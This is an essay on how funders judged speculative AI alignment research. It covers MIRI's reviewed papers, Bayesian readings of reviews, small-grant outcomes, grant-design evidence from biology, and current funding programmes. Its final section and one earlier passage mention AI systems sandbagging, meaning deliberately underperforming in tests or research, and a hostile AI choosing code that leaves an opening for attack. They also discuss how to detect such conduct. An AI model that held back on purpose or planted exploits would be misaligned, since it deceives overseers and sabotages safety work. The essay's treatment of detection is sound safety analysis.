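Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, reports how he expected an outside reviewer to rate the papers. He gave "Inductive Coherence", a paper on logical uncertainty, a 20% chance of being called good, 60% "meh" and 20% bad. He gave a companion paper only an 8% chance of being called good.

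If he was right, a lukewarm review said very little. Suppose you start out 50% confident that a paper represents real progress. Reviewers fail to be impressed by 80% of papers that do, as Soares predicted, and by 95% of papers that don't, which is an invented figure. After a lukewarm review, your confidence should be

(0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 46%

The estimated probability that the paper is good has hardly changed. An enthusiastic review would have raised it to 80%, because reviewers would praise 20% of the good papers and only 5% of the others.

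The advisers' verdict should count for more, because Soares thought MIRI's work could impress them. He gave a 45% chance that they would think "Inductive Coherence" was good progress on MIRI's own terms. He had also given the paper by Fallenstein and Kumar a 10% chance of a good review from the outside reviewers, and it got the most favourable one.

Yudkowsky had a more basic objection to judging MIRI by how hard its mathematics looked. In comments that Soares included with his own, Yudkowsky wrote that a technique people could use in a safe AI system would probably have a very simple core, and a reviewer would think "Oh I could have thought of that". He took difficult proofs as a sign that MIRI was still confused about a subject. A funder who accepted this argument would have almost no way to tell good ideas from trivial ones, because both often look obvious afterwards. Soares suggested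 that judging MIRI would become easier as it built up a record of solving or failing to solve problems.

MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" and mostly in line with Soares's predictions. It linked to the funder's collection, Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), which lets others check how carefully the reviewers read the papers.

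### From $500,000 to $7.7 million

Open Philanthropy renewed its support for MIRI sooner than it had planned, with $3.75 million over three years from 2017. It did so mainly because an outside machine-learning researcher had given logical induction an enthusiastic review. The balance of its advisers' opinions had not changed, and Open Philanthropy wrote that it would not normally make such a grant on one review alone. It had also made other grants in the field by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach. It now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget.

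One enthusiastic reviewer can reasonably outweigh several lukewarm ones if praise is rare and hard to earn, but it matters how many people the funder asked. With the figures above and ten independent reviewers, the chance that at least one would praise a useless result is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, compared with about 89% for a good result. Hearing only that somebody was enthusiastic should raise your confidence from 50% to 69%, not to 80%. Open Philanthropy did not report how many people it had approached about logical induction.

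Later grants came with much less explanation. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) describes the pros and cons as much the same as before. A committee set the amount at $2,652,500 over two years. Open Philanthropy gave nearly the same explanation for a $7,703,750 grant in 2020. Neither account includes a new technical review.

The committee consisted of staff and trusted outside advisers. Each member proposed how to divide a fixed budget among several organisations, and Open Philanthropy averaged the proposals. If four members proposed $1 million for an organisation and a fifth proposed $6 million, it would get $2 million, whereas a majority vote would have given it $1 million. One enthusiastic member could therefore increase a grant, which suited hits-based giving.

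Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* acknowledges weaknesses in this arrangement. The funder found it hard to understand these organisations well enough to hold them to account, given how much of their funding it provided. It also thought other donors sometimes assumed its investigations were deeper than they were. It ended the committee in February 2022.

The 2020 grant and the remainder of the 2019 grant came to $4.38 million a year for two years, roughly 60% of the budget MIRI (2020) expected. That was nearly three times the yearly sum Open Philanthropy had declined to give in 2016. By then MIRI was keeping new results private by default, so outsiders had less to judge than they had during the review. Good Ventures, the foundation that paid for most of the grant, dates the award to February (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, 2020). Ten months later, Soares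 wrote that MIRI's main research push had largely failed.

### How the forecasts turned out

The advisers' strongest forecast has held up so far. Ten years into the 20 it covers, leading companies still have no known use for MIRI's theorems.

The outside reviewers were worse at judging mathematics. They thought the two papers on logical uncertainty were unimportant and the research was unlikely to lead anywhere, but the papers led directly to logical induction. The first described a way to assign probabilities consistently with logical relationships, so that two statements that can't both be true never get probabilities adding up to more than 1. The second described a way to learn from patterns, such as the digits of pi. The simplest methods for doing these were incompatible, and logical induction came from attempts to combine them. Soares agreed that neither paper was compelling by itself.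 A reviewer who saw only one of them could easily have missed why MIRI cared about it.

Open Philanthropy's guess that MIRI would do good in ways nobody could foresee also looks right, given how far the idea of deceptive alignment has spread. Open Philanthropy had hoped that MIRI's newer research agenda, on machine learning, might produce something more impressive, but it did not mention any results from that agenda in its later explanations.

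Dewey published an assessment in 2017. He gave a 10% chance that MIRI's work on agent design, if it reached maturity, would significantly help people build aligned AI. He thought training AI systems to reason from human examples and feedback was more promising, and was confident that this approach would apply to early advanced systems. The approach did apply, in the form of RLHF, but the harder part of his forecast was about AI that people cannot evaluate.

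Karnofsky had said a hits-based funder should accept about a 10% chance of success. Dewey wanted to support some of this research, but thought MIRI was already about the right size for it. The funder and MIRI's supporters therefore disagreed more about how much funding a long shot should get than about whether MIRI was one.

### Did the money follow prestige?

Richard Ngo thinks Open Philanthropy gave MIRI far too little because it paid too much attention to prestige. By his account, Karnofsky heard MIRI's arguments about AI in 2007 but gave great weight to its lack of impressive endorsements. He took the risk more seriously after well-known people praised Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Ngo argues that prestige misled Karnofsky for eight years, and that Karnofsky then sent most of the money to prestigious institutions rather than to the people who had been right early.

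The figures partly support this. Stuart Russell's new centre at Berkeley received about ten times as much as MIRI in 2016. In 2017, by Ngo's count, MIRI got $3.75 million, university groups got almost $10 million and OpenAI got $30 million, so MIRI's share was about 9%. Without the OpenAI grant, MIRI's share rises to about 27%, which is a lot for a small institute whose research the funder's advisers doubted.

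The 2017 renewal is better evidence for Ngo's view, although it was generous. When Open Philanthropy explained why one review had changed its mind, it noted that the machine-learning community generally regarded the reviewer as outstanding. The same arguments from an unknown reviewer would presumably have counted for less.

A funder that can't follow the mathematics has to rely on other people's judgment. Dewey expected that if MIRI were doing good basic science, a reasonable number of AI researchers would recognise it, even if its style was unfamiliar. The reviewers had mostly described the papers accurately, so he didn't think they had misunderstood them. Researchers had also taken up other ideas from MIRI, such as corrigibility, which suggested they weren't rejecting everything it produced. He also expected most of the benefit of early grants to come from drawing more people into the field,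 so it mattered whether AI researchers liked an approach, even if they were wrong about it.

Ngo objects that this meant deferring to the taste of people who did not yet take the risk seriously. In 2016, Soares said he thought MIRI's best results came from picking "low-hanging fruit on strange branches", meaning problems that were not especially hard but did not fit any established field. Experts from the established fields may be poor judges of such work. A few philosophers who had studied MIRI's decision theory persuaded Dewey that it was a significant advance, although few of their colleagues were convinced.

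The four advisers were a better choice than outside professors in that they cared about alignment, but all four also worked on competing bets. Christiano and Amodei went on to propose debate, Olah led interpretability research, and Steinhardt helped develop CCS, the method of looking for truth inside a language model. Researchers usually work on what they think is most promising, so such a panel would tend to find MIRI's approach less promising than its members' own. There is no sign that they were unfair, and the most favourable of them, Christiano, had collaborated with MIRI.

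Critics of Ngo also doubted that more money would have helped. One argued that MIRI had its own bad strategy, a plan for a small team to build a self-improving AI, and that a larger grant in 2016 would have paid for it. Others questioned whether MIRI still had that plan in 2016. Ngo thought the plan would have failed harmlessly anyway, because its first step was to solve agent foundations.

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky said he believed that Open Philanthropy was wrong about when powerful AI would arrive and how likely it was to end in ruin, and that these mistakes determined its funding. But expecting AI sooner would not have helped the case for MIRI's theorems, because the advisers thought those theorems were least likely to be useful if deep learning produced powerful AI quickly.

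### Looking back at small grants

The Long-Term Future Fund made many more grants than Open Philanthropy made to MIRI, so evaluators can come closer to counting outcomes. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Nuño Sempere (2021) looked up the outcomes of grants from two early rounds, at least two years after the fund made them. The larger round paid $875,150 to 21 recipients (Long-Term Future Fund, *April 2019*, 2019).

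| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Sempere left out another five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest.

The result depends most on the six grants with very little information. The number of grants that did at least as well as expected is 11 of 23 (48%) if all six failed and 17 (74%) if all six succeeded. These six were larger than average, so the range is wider when measured by money, from 41% to 76%. Sempere put the success rate at 30 to 40%, lower than the counts suggest, and at first found it disappointing, but thought it might show that the fund was taking about the right amount of risk.

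Sempere deliberately kept the study quick, searching Google and two online forums, mostly without contacting the funding recipients. Some recipients turned out to have produced work that was unpublished or hard to find, so the search could miss what a recipient had done. Outsiders can't check most of the individual verdicts because Sempere kept them private to avoid hurting people who had taken reasonable risks.

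One of the two published examples is a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles to make videos about AI alignment. His videos had averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere rated this "more successful than expected", but noted that the value depended on whether the videos led people to become researchers or donors, or changed society in some other way, which was much harder to measure.

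The categories are also a poor fit for hits-based giving. If a grant has a 10% chance of a major discovery and produces nothing, it has arguably gone as expected, but most people would call it unsuccessful. Counting grants equally also makes it hard to see the rare large success on which the approach depends. Even so, the fund could easily have collected this information, and Sempere was surprised that neither the fund nor a large donor had already done so.

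### Other ways to keep score

Publications and citations are easy to count, which is why Open Philanthropy planned to track papers and talks when it helped fund the 2015 grants. These counts measure attention more than success. Every paper that found a fault in sparse autoencoders had to cite the work it was criticising, so criticism raised the method's citation count. Counting papers would also have been useless for judging MIRI's undisclosed research.

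A prize works better if the judges can recognise a solution. In 2016, Soares told Open Philanthropy that MIRI would spend any money beyond a budget of $3–4 million on prizes for open technical questions, and that it would like to offer $5 million. Judges could check an answer to a mathematical question, but that would not tell them whether the question mattered for AI safety. The first of ARC's two contests, the ELK prizes, was for exactly the problem ARC cared about, but nobody solved it. The second was easy to score but only covered random networks.

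When a company adopts a method, it has at least found that the method has some effect on a real model. But companies mostly adopt what helps with the systems they have now, and many of these bets were meant for systems that don't exist yet. If judged by adoption, a method that only becomes necessary once AI is more capable than its supervisors would look like a failure until then.

Dewey's emphasis on people suggests counting researchers instead. The funder's 2016 review missed one when it left out a MIRI paper on how agents can learn to predict each other, which Soares thought had at least a 40% chance of impressing outside reviewers. The paper's first author, Jan Leike, later co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team. It is hard to credit a grant with a career, though, because a talented person might have entered the field anyway, and some people who entered it went on to make AI more capable.

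Researchers can also set their own targets in advance. These targets usually match the bet's purpose most closely, but a group that sets itself a hard test, as Olah did for interpretability, will look worse than one that sets an easy test.

Funders can instead judge the whole collection of grants. *Daniel Dewey on MIRI's highly reliable agent design work* quotes the argument that a research programme is worth funding if it covers reasonable assumptions that no other group is exploring. MIRI's programme met this condition. The argument is a good reason to start funding something unusual, but it doesn't help a funder decide when to stop, because an approach can fail for years and still be unlike everything else.

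On the more familiar yardsticks, the four main bets come out roughly as follows:

| Yardstick | Agent foundations | Debate | Eliciting latent knowledge | Mechanistic interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert opinion | Mixed: poor reviews in 2016, an excellent one in 2017 | Good: the UK AI Security Institute made it an early priority | Mixed: researchers dispute the worst-case rule | Mixed: leading teams disagree about the original aim |
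| Follow-up research | Small field | Steady: new protocols and experiments | Steady, but mostly on easier problems | Large: hundreds of researchers |
| Prizes and public tests | No decisive test | No agreed test for obfuscated arguments | $274,000 awarded, no solution | No method passes the strictest test |
| Use by AI companies | Concepts only | Research experiments | Research on lie detectors and confessions | Part of Anthropic's release tests |
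| People | Few, but some became influential | Few, including the founder of METR | Few, including later leaders at ARC and Anthropic | Many, including founders of companies |
| Researchers' original aim | No complete theory | Better answers in one training experiment, but not honest debaters | Unsolved | Met for a few parts of an image network |

Interpretability comes first if the measure is people, follow-up research or use by companies. Judged only by the original aim, it has no clear lead over debate, despite having had far more researchers. The ELK contest looks like a failure judged by solutions but a success judged by the people ARC found. Agent foundations looks nearly worthless if only theorems that companies use count, and much better if it also gets credit for the ideas its researchers gave to others.

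The measures give the most conflicting results for RLHF. Companies have adopted it more widely than anything else in the table, and its developers became some of the most influential people in the field. But Ngo considers that success the main evidence that alignment research went wrong.

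## What does the record suggest for funding speculative work?

Few of the speculative bets clearly achieved what their researchers set out to do. A funder could reasonably ask whether long shots in alignment are worth paying for at all, but a short run of failures is weaker evidence against them than it seems.

If 20 speculative grants all fail, that is only weak evidence that each had a 1% chance of a large success rather than a 5% chance. If the grants' outcomes are independent, the probability that all 20 fail is about 82% (0.99²⁰) at the lower figure and about 36% (0.95²⁰) at the higher one, a ratio of about 2.3 to 1. Someone who initially thought the two figures equally likely should end up about 70% confident in the lower one. It would take 56 failures in a row to reach odds of 10 to 1.

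A success moves the odds further. At least one of the 20 grants will succeed 64% of the time if each has a 5% chance, and 18% of the time if each has a 1% chance, so a success favours the 5% figure by about 3.5 to 1. Whether RLHF counts as a success therefore matters a great deal to a funder. If it does, there is good evidence that long shots can succeed, but if Ngo is right that it mainly sped up AI, the record is a list of failures with some useful by-products.

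### Bets that share a guess

These figures assume that the grants succeed or fail independently. Suppose instead that all 20 depend on one assumption, which has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, each grant has a 10% chance of success, and if it is false, none can succeed. The average chance is still 5%, but the probability that all 20 fail is now

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9²⁰ ≈ 56%

| Portfolio of 20 grants | Average chance of success per grant | Chance that all 20 fail |
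|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5% | 36% |
| Independent | 1% | 82% |
| All depend on one assumption | 5% | 56% |
| Two groups of ten, each with its own assumption | 5% | 45% |

In the third case, total failure lowers the probability of the assumption from 50% to 11%, and the next grant that relies on it has about a 1% chance of success. But the failures are almost no evidence about grants that rely on a different assumption. A funder can also remove about half of the extra risk, without finding better projects, by splitting the money between two unrelated assumptions.

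In alignment, the main shared guess was about how people would build powerful AI. MIRI's work on logical uncertainty, cooperating programs and decision theory needed developers who understood their systems' reasoning well enough to apply a theorem to it. All three lines of work lost most of their practical value when companies trained ever larger networks instead. Because one wrong guess explains most of that loss, counting them as three separate failures exaggerates the evidence against mathematical theory. The research on debate and interpretability relied on the opposite guess and benefited when it came true.

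Most long shots also matter much more if ordinary methods fail. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had worked at Redwood Research, quit his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work, Transformer reports. He thinks current methods will be enough, since developers can fail many times and learn from their mistakes. If he is right, nearly all the long shots lose value together. That is less worrying than a wrong guess about technology, because they would lose value as fire insurance does when a house doesn't burn down. A funder should ask what a project would be worth if ordinary training stopped working. The good behaviour of today's models is only weak evidence about whether ordinary training will keep working.

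### Longer grants and a stricter second review

Other sciences have much longer funding records than alignment research. In 1980, the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health to pay for three projects. Reviewers liked two and advised him to drop the third, a way to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into the third, and within four years he had strong evidence that it could work. When he applied for renewal, the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." In 2007, he shared a Nobel Prize for the work.

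One famous success proves little. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) offers broader evidence by comparing two ways of funding biologists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute appoints scientists for five years at a time, lets them change direction and keeps paying for two years if it decides not to renew. A typical NIH grant funds a specified project for three to five years, and the NIH is much less forgiving of failure at renewal. The final comparison covered 69 Hughes scientists and 348 others who had won prestigious early-career prizes.

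After appointment, the Hughes scientists published 39% more papers than the comparison group, and nearly twice as many in the top 1% by citations. They also failed more often, with about 35% more papers that were cited less than anything they had published before. They seem to have taken bigger risks, which makes it less likely that the institute had simply picked people who were about to do well.

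The funding was not assigned at random, however. Azoulay and his co-authors gave more weight to prizewinners who resembled the Hughes scientists, but they could not rule out that the institute was good at spotting people ready to try something new. Hughes scientists also had more money, and they did not publish more papers per dollar. Nintil's *HHMI and NIH* suggests that the effect may be too large to be true and that the approach is unlikely to work beyond a small elite.

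The timing is the most useful finding for alignment. The two groups had similar results for about three years, and the Hughes scientists did better only after four or five. Nesvisky (2016) describes research that found a similar pattern in individual papers, in which highly novel papers had less impact early and more later. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants lasted three years at most, and an average Long-Term Future Fund grant supported one researcher for some months. Schmidt Sciences' latest call, *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*, offers one to three years of funding. A funder who checked the Hughes scientists' results on any of these schedules would have seen no benefit. But a funder who expects transformative AI within a few years cannot wait four or five years for results.

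At the Hughes institute's first review, a scientist's output made no measurable difference to the chance of renewal, and the institute dropped about 15% of its scientists. At the second review, output mattered a good deal and the institute dropped 28%. Open Philanthropy did nearly the opposite with MIRI, reviewing it most thoroughly before the first and smallest general grant and reporting no new technical review before the largest. Setting the date of a strict second review in advance would let a funder be patient without renewing a grant out of habit, though the Hughes results don't prove that such a review caused the later successes.

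### How much reviewers can predict

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment in a real grant competition at a US medical school. They randomly assigned each of 142 researchers 15 of the 150 proposals to score, without the applicants' names. On a scale that ran up to 10, reviewers whose own work was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower than the most distant reviewers did. Ranking the proposals by the closest experts' scores alone moved them by an average of about 32 places.

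Boudreau's team thinks experts give lower scores to proposals close to their own work because they notice more flaws in them. Rivalry could also explain the lower scores, but reviewers were no harsher towards close proposals that were also highly novel, which would have threatened their own work most. A low score from a specialist may therefore mean less than the same score from an outsider, and a funder should compare it with the specialist's other scores.

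A little novelty raised a proposal's score, but the most novel fifth of proposals scored markedly lower. This result is less certain because researchers can't randomly vary a proposal's novelty while keeping everything else the same. The team controlled for the applicants' records and the proposals' topics, but very novel ideas may work less often, and nobody followed the projects to find out whether they do.

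The experiment is a reason to be cautious about rejecting unusual research after a few lukewarm reviews, though it does not show that MIRI's reviewers in 2016 were unfair, because they read finished papers rather than proposals. A hits-based funder cares about the best possible result as well as the average, and a single score can hide a small chance of a very large success.

Two economists who studied more than 130,000 NIH grants found that reviewers' scores did predict how productive the grants would be. Among applicants with similar careers, a score about ten points worse on the NIH's 100-point scale was associated with 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer related patents. The scores also predicted which grants would lead to the most heavily cited papers, so reviewers had some ability to recognize potential breakthroughs.

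Fang, Bowen and Casadevall reanalysed the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, keeping only the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20%, where most funding decisions now fall. Within that group, scores explained about 1% of the variation in results. A grant with above-average citations had a better score than one with below-average citations only 54% of the time. Even among grants with a perfect score, 17% led to no citations.

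Both analyses can be right. Grants led to an average of 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. A 15% difference is about 44 citations, which is easy to detect across 100,000 grants but almost useless for choosing between two. Neither analysis included rejected applications, so neither can show how many breakthroughs reviewers turned away.

Citations are also a poor measure of whether research makes advanced AI safer. But NIH reviewers were judging established fields, where results arrived within a few years. Experts are unlikely to do better at predicting which alignment research will matter for AI systems that don't exist yet. Fang and colleagues suggest having reviewers pick the best fifth of proposals and then choosing among those by lottery, as New Zealand's Health Research Council has done for one type of grant. Reviewers would also no longer have to defend small score differences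 that predict almost nothing.

### What funders do now

In the spring of 2025, Open Philanthropy invited applications for about $40 million in funding. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) lists 21 research areas, with typical grants ranging from $50,000 to $5 million. Applicants first had to submit only 300 words, and Open Philanthropy promised a reply within two weeks. This short first step makes it easier to propose something odd, but the list favours some kinds of work. Open Philanthropy marked three areas as having a high bar, including new "moonshots" for aligning superintelligence and conceptual research on the risks, and encouraged applicants to choose other areas if they could.

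In the same document, Open Philanthropy saw an "important and salient possibility" that no current approach would be enough for superintelligence. It did favour some theory, including work on estimating rare misbehaviour from a network's internals, which is close to ARC's research. But it preferred theory with a fairly clear target, and it acknowledged that the list leaned towards areas its evaluators knew.

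Most of the 21 areas also assume that powerful AI will resemble today's language models. That is a much better guess now than it was in 2015, but if it is wrong, many of these bets could fail together. A funder could reserve a small part of each funding call for work that would matter in that case, and choose among the sensible proposals by lottery.

The organisation's grantmaking has since become much faster and larger. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Coefficient Giving expects transformative AI sooner than it used to, and wants organisations to be ready if other donors bring much more money.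 Fang's results give some support to faster approval, since a longer investigation may add little once a proposal is clearly good.

The same finding is less reassuring about very large grants, because a funder that can barely rank good proposals should hesitate to put a large share of its money on one. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million to Resolution, the nonprofit Irving co-founded, which is four times the planned budget of the whole 2025 call. Resolution brought together people from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a group that works on singular learning theory, so the grant funds more than one line of research, but its success still depends on one set of leaders.

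According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the aim is to make progress towards higher-confidence alignment or find evidence of what stands in the way. A well-documented obstacle would be a useful result, as Barnes and Christiano's work on obfuscated arguments was. NeuronFeed's *Resolution secures $160M grant to accelerate AI alignment research* reports that $52 million of the grant depends on hiring and computing targets. Those targets test whether Resolution can grow, which is easier to measure than whether its research is working.

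### Cutting an agenda into smaller problems

The UK AI Security Institute chooses what to fund by sketching safety cases like the one for debate. It turns the gaps in each argument into problems that specialists in existing fields can work on without first studying alignment, then funds the work, largely through the £30 million Alignment Project. OpenAI added $7.5 million, saying in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that it wanted to support independent research and conceptual approaches that people can pursue outside the leading companies.

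One problem on the institute's list concerns requests with many acceptable answers. An enormous number of programs could satisfy a request for code, for example, and a hostile AI system could choose one that leaves an opening for a later attack. A specialist in algorithms could look for a way to randomize the choice enough that the system can't exploit it. Another problem is to find the inputs that would make a model misbehave, which could draw on interpretability or singular learning theory. The institute thinks there are already enough well-defined problems to occupy ten times as many alignment theorists.

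Dividing the debate plan into subproblems could have avoided some of the difficulty with MIRI's reviews, because a complexity theorist can judge a result in complexity theory even if nobody agrees about alignment. Many of the subproblems would also still be worth solving if debate failed. One reader of the plan doubted that debate would work but thought its subproblems would be useful anyway. The reader also warned that some of them, such as correcting every systematic human error, may be as hard to define as alignment itself.

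A safety argument also fails if any essential gap is left unfilled, whereas a hits-based funder needs only one large success from a collection of long shots. If there are five independent gaps and specialists have a 70% chance of filling each, the chance of filling all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Most of the grants would succeed, but the funder might still have no argument that a system is safe. The funder should therefore report progress on the whole argument as well as the number of problems solved.

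### Has AI made theory cheaper?

Mathematicians have started to move into the field. Hemmadi (2026) reports that Jacob Tsimerman, who won the Fields Medal in July 2026, will be scientific director of a new Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which aims to quantify the risks of AI. Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million for the institute 12 days after the first conversation.

AI systems now make or assist with major mathematical breakthroughs. In May 2026, an OpenAI model made a crucial finding on a geometry problem that Tsimerman had tried to solve. He called it "a really impressive piece of work", Hemmadi reports.

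Mathematicians had already settled on the geometry question, whereas alignment theorists often spend years trying to find the right question. Suppose a theorist spends half their time deciding what to prove and half proving it. If proving becomes 100 times faster, the research as a whole becomes only about twice as fast. If proving takes up 90% of the time instead, the same speedup makes the research about nine times as fast.

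The largest savings should therefore be on problems with a precise statement, such as ARC's formal conjectures or the lists that Levine and the UK institute have published. AI may help much less with defining honesty, or with mechanistic anomaly detection, which nobody at ARC has turned into a conjecture. This makes people who can state good problems more valuable to funders, relative to people who can solve them. Funders might also do well to support the people who state problems now and leave some of the proofs until they cost less, although Coefficient Giving points out that organisations need time to hire and plan.

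Making proofs easier to produce also weakens one of MIRI's reasons for giving up on agent foundations, that theory progressed too slowly. But the systems that speed up theory also bring powerful AI closer, so theorists may have less time to use them. Whether automated research can be fast enough is one of the main questions Resolution's founders list for their organisation.

So far, automation has gone furthest where a computer can score the result, as with the alignment failures that Chen and colleagues gave to AI agents in Anthropic's fellowship programme. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the computing used to train the models, while the human researchers used for comparison earned $150 an hour. At those rates, running five agents for 48 hours cost $960, less than the $1,200 one researcher would earn in an eight-hour day.

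The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which people had proposed ideas. The agents had an advantage, because they could test and revise about 150 methods while the 28 researchers could not revise theirs. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference. But when the agents worked towards only one benchmark, their improvements did not carry over to new tests. Somebody still has to build several good measures of a problem before agents like these can work on it, and nobody knows how to do that for ELK or scalable oversight.

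An AI system might also hold back on purpose. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy asked for ways to test whether models could "sandbag", or act less capable than they are in tests for dangerous abilities. A model could also sandbag when doing research, and UK AISI wants honest systems partly so that they can work on alignment without a risk of sabotage.

A proof checker would catch a false proof, but it wouldn't reveal that a model had failed to find a proof it could have found. This matters because funders may start to treat a failed search by AI agents as cheap evidence that an idea is wrong. If each of 20 independent attempts has a 20% chance of success, all of them fail about 1% of the time. If the model holds back and the chance drops to 10%, they all fail about 12% of the time. Funders could test whether a model is holding back by mixing problems with known solutions with open ones,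 and by giving agents the same conjecture with and without mentioning AI safety.
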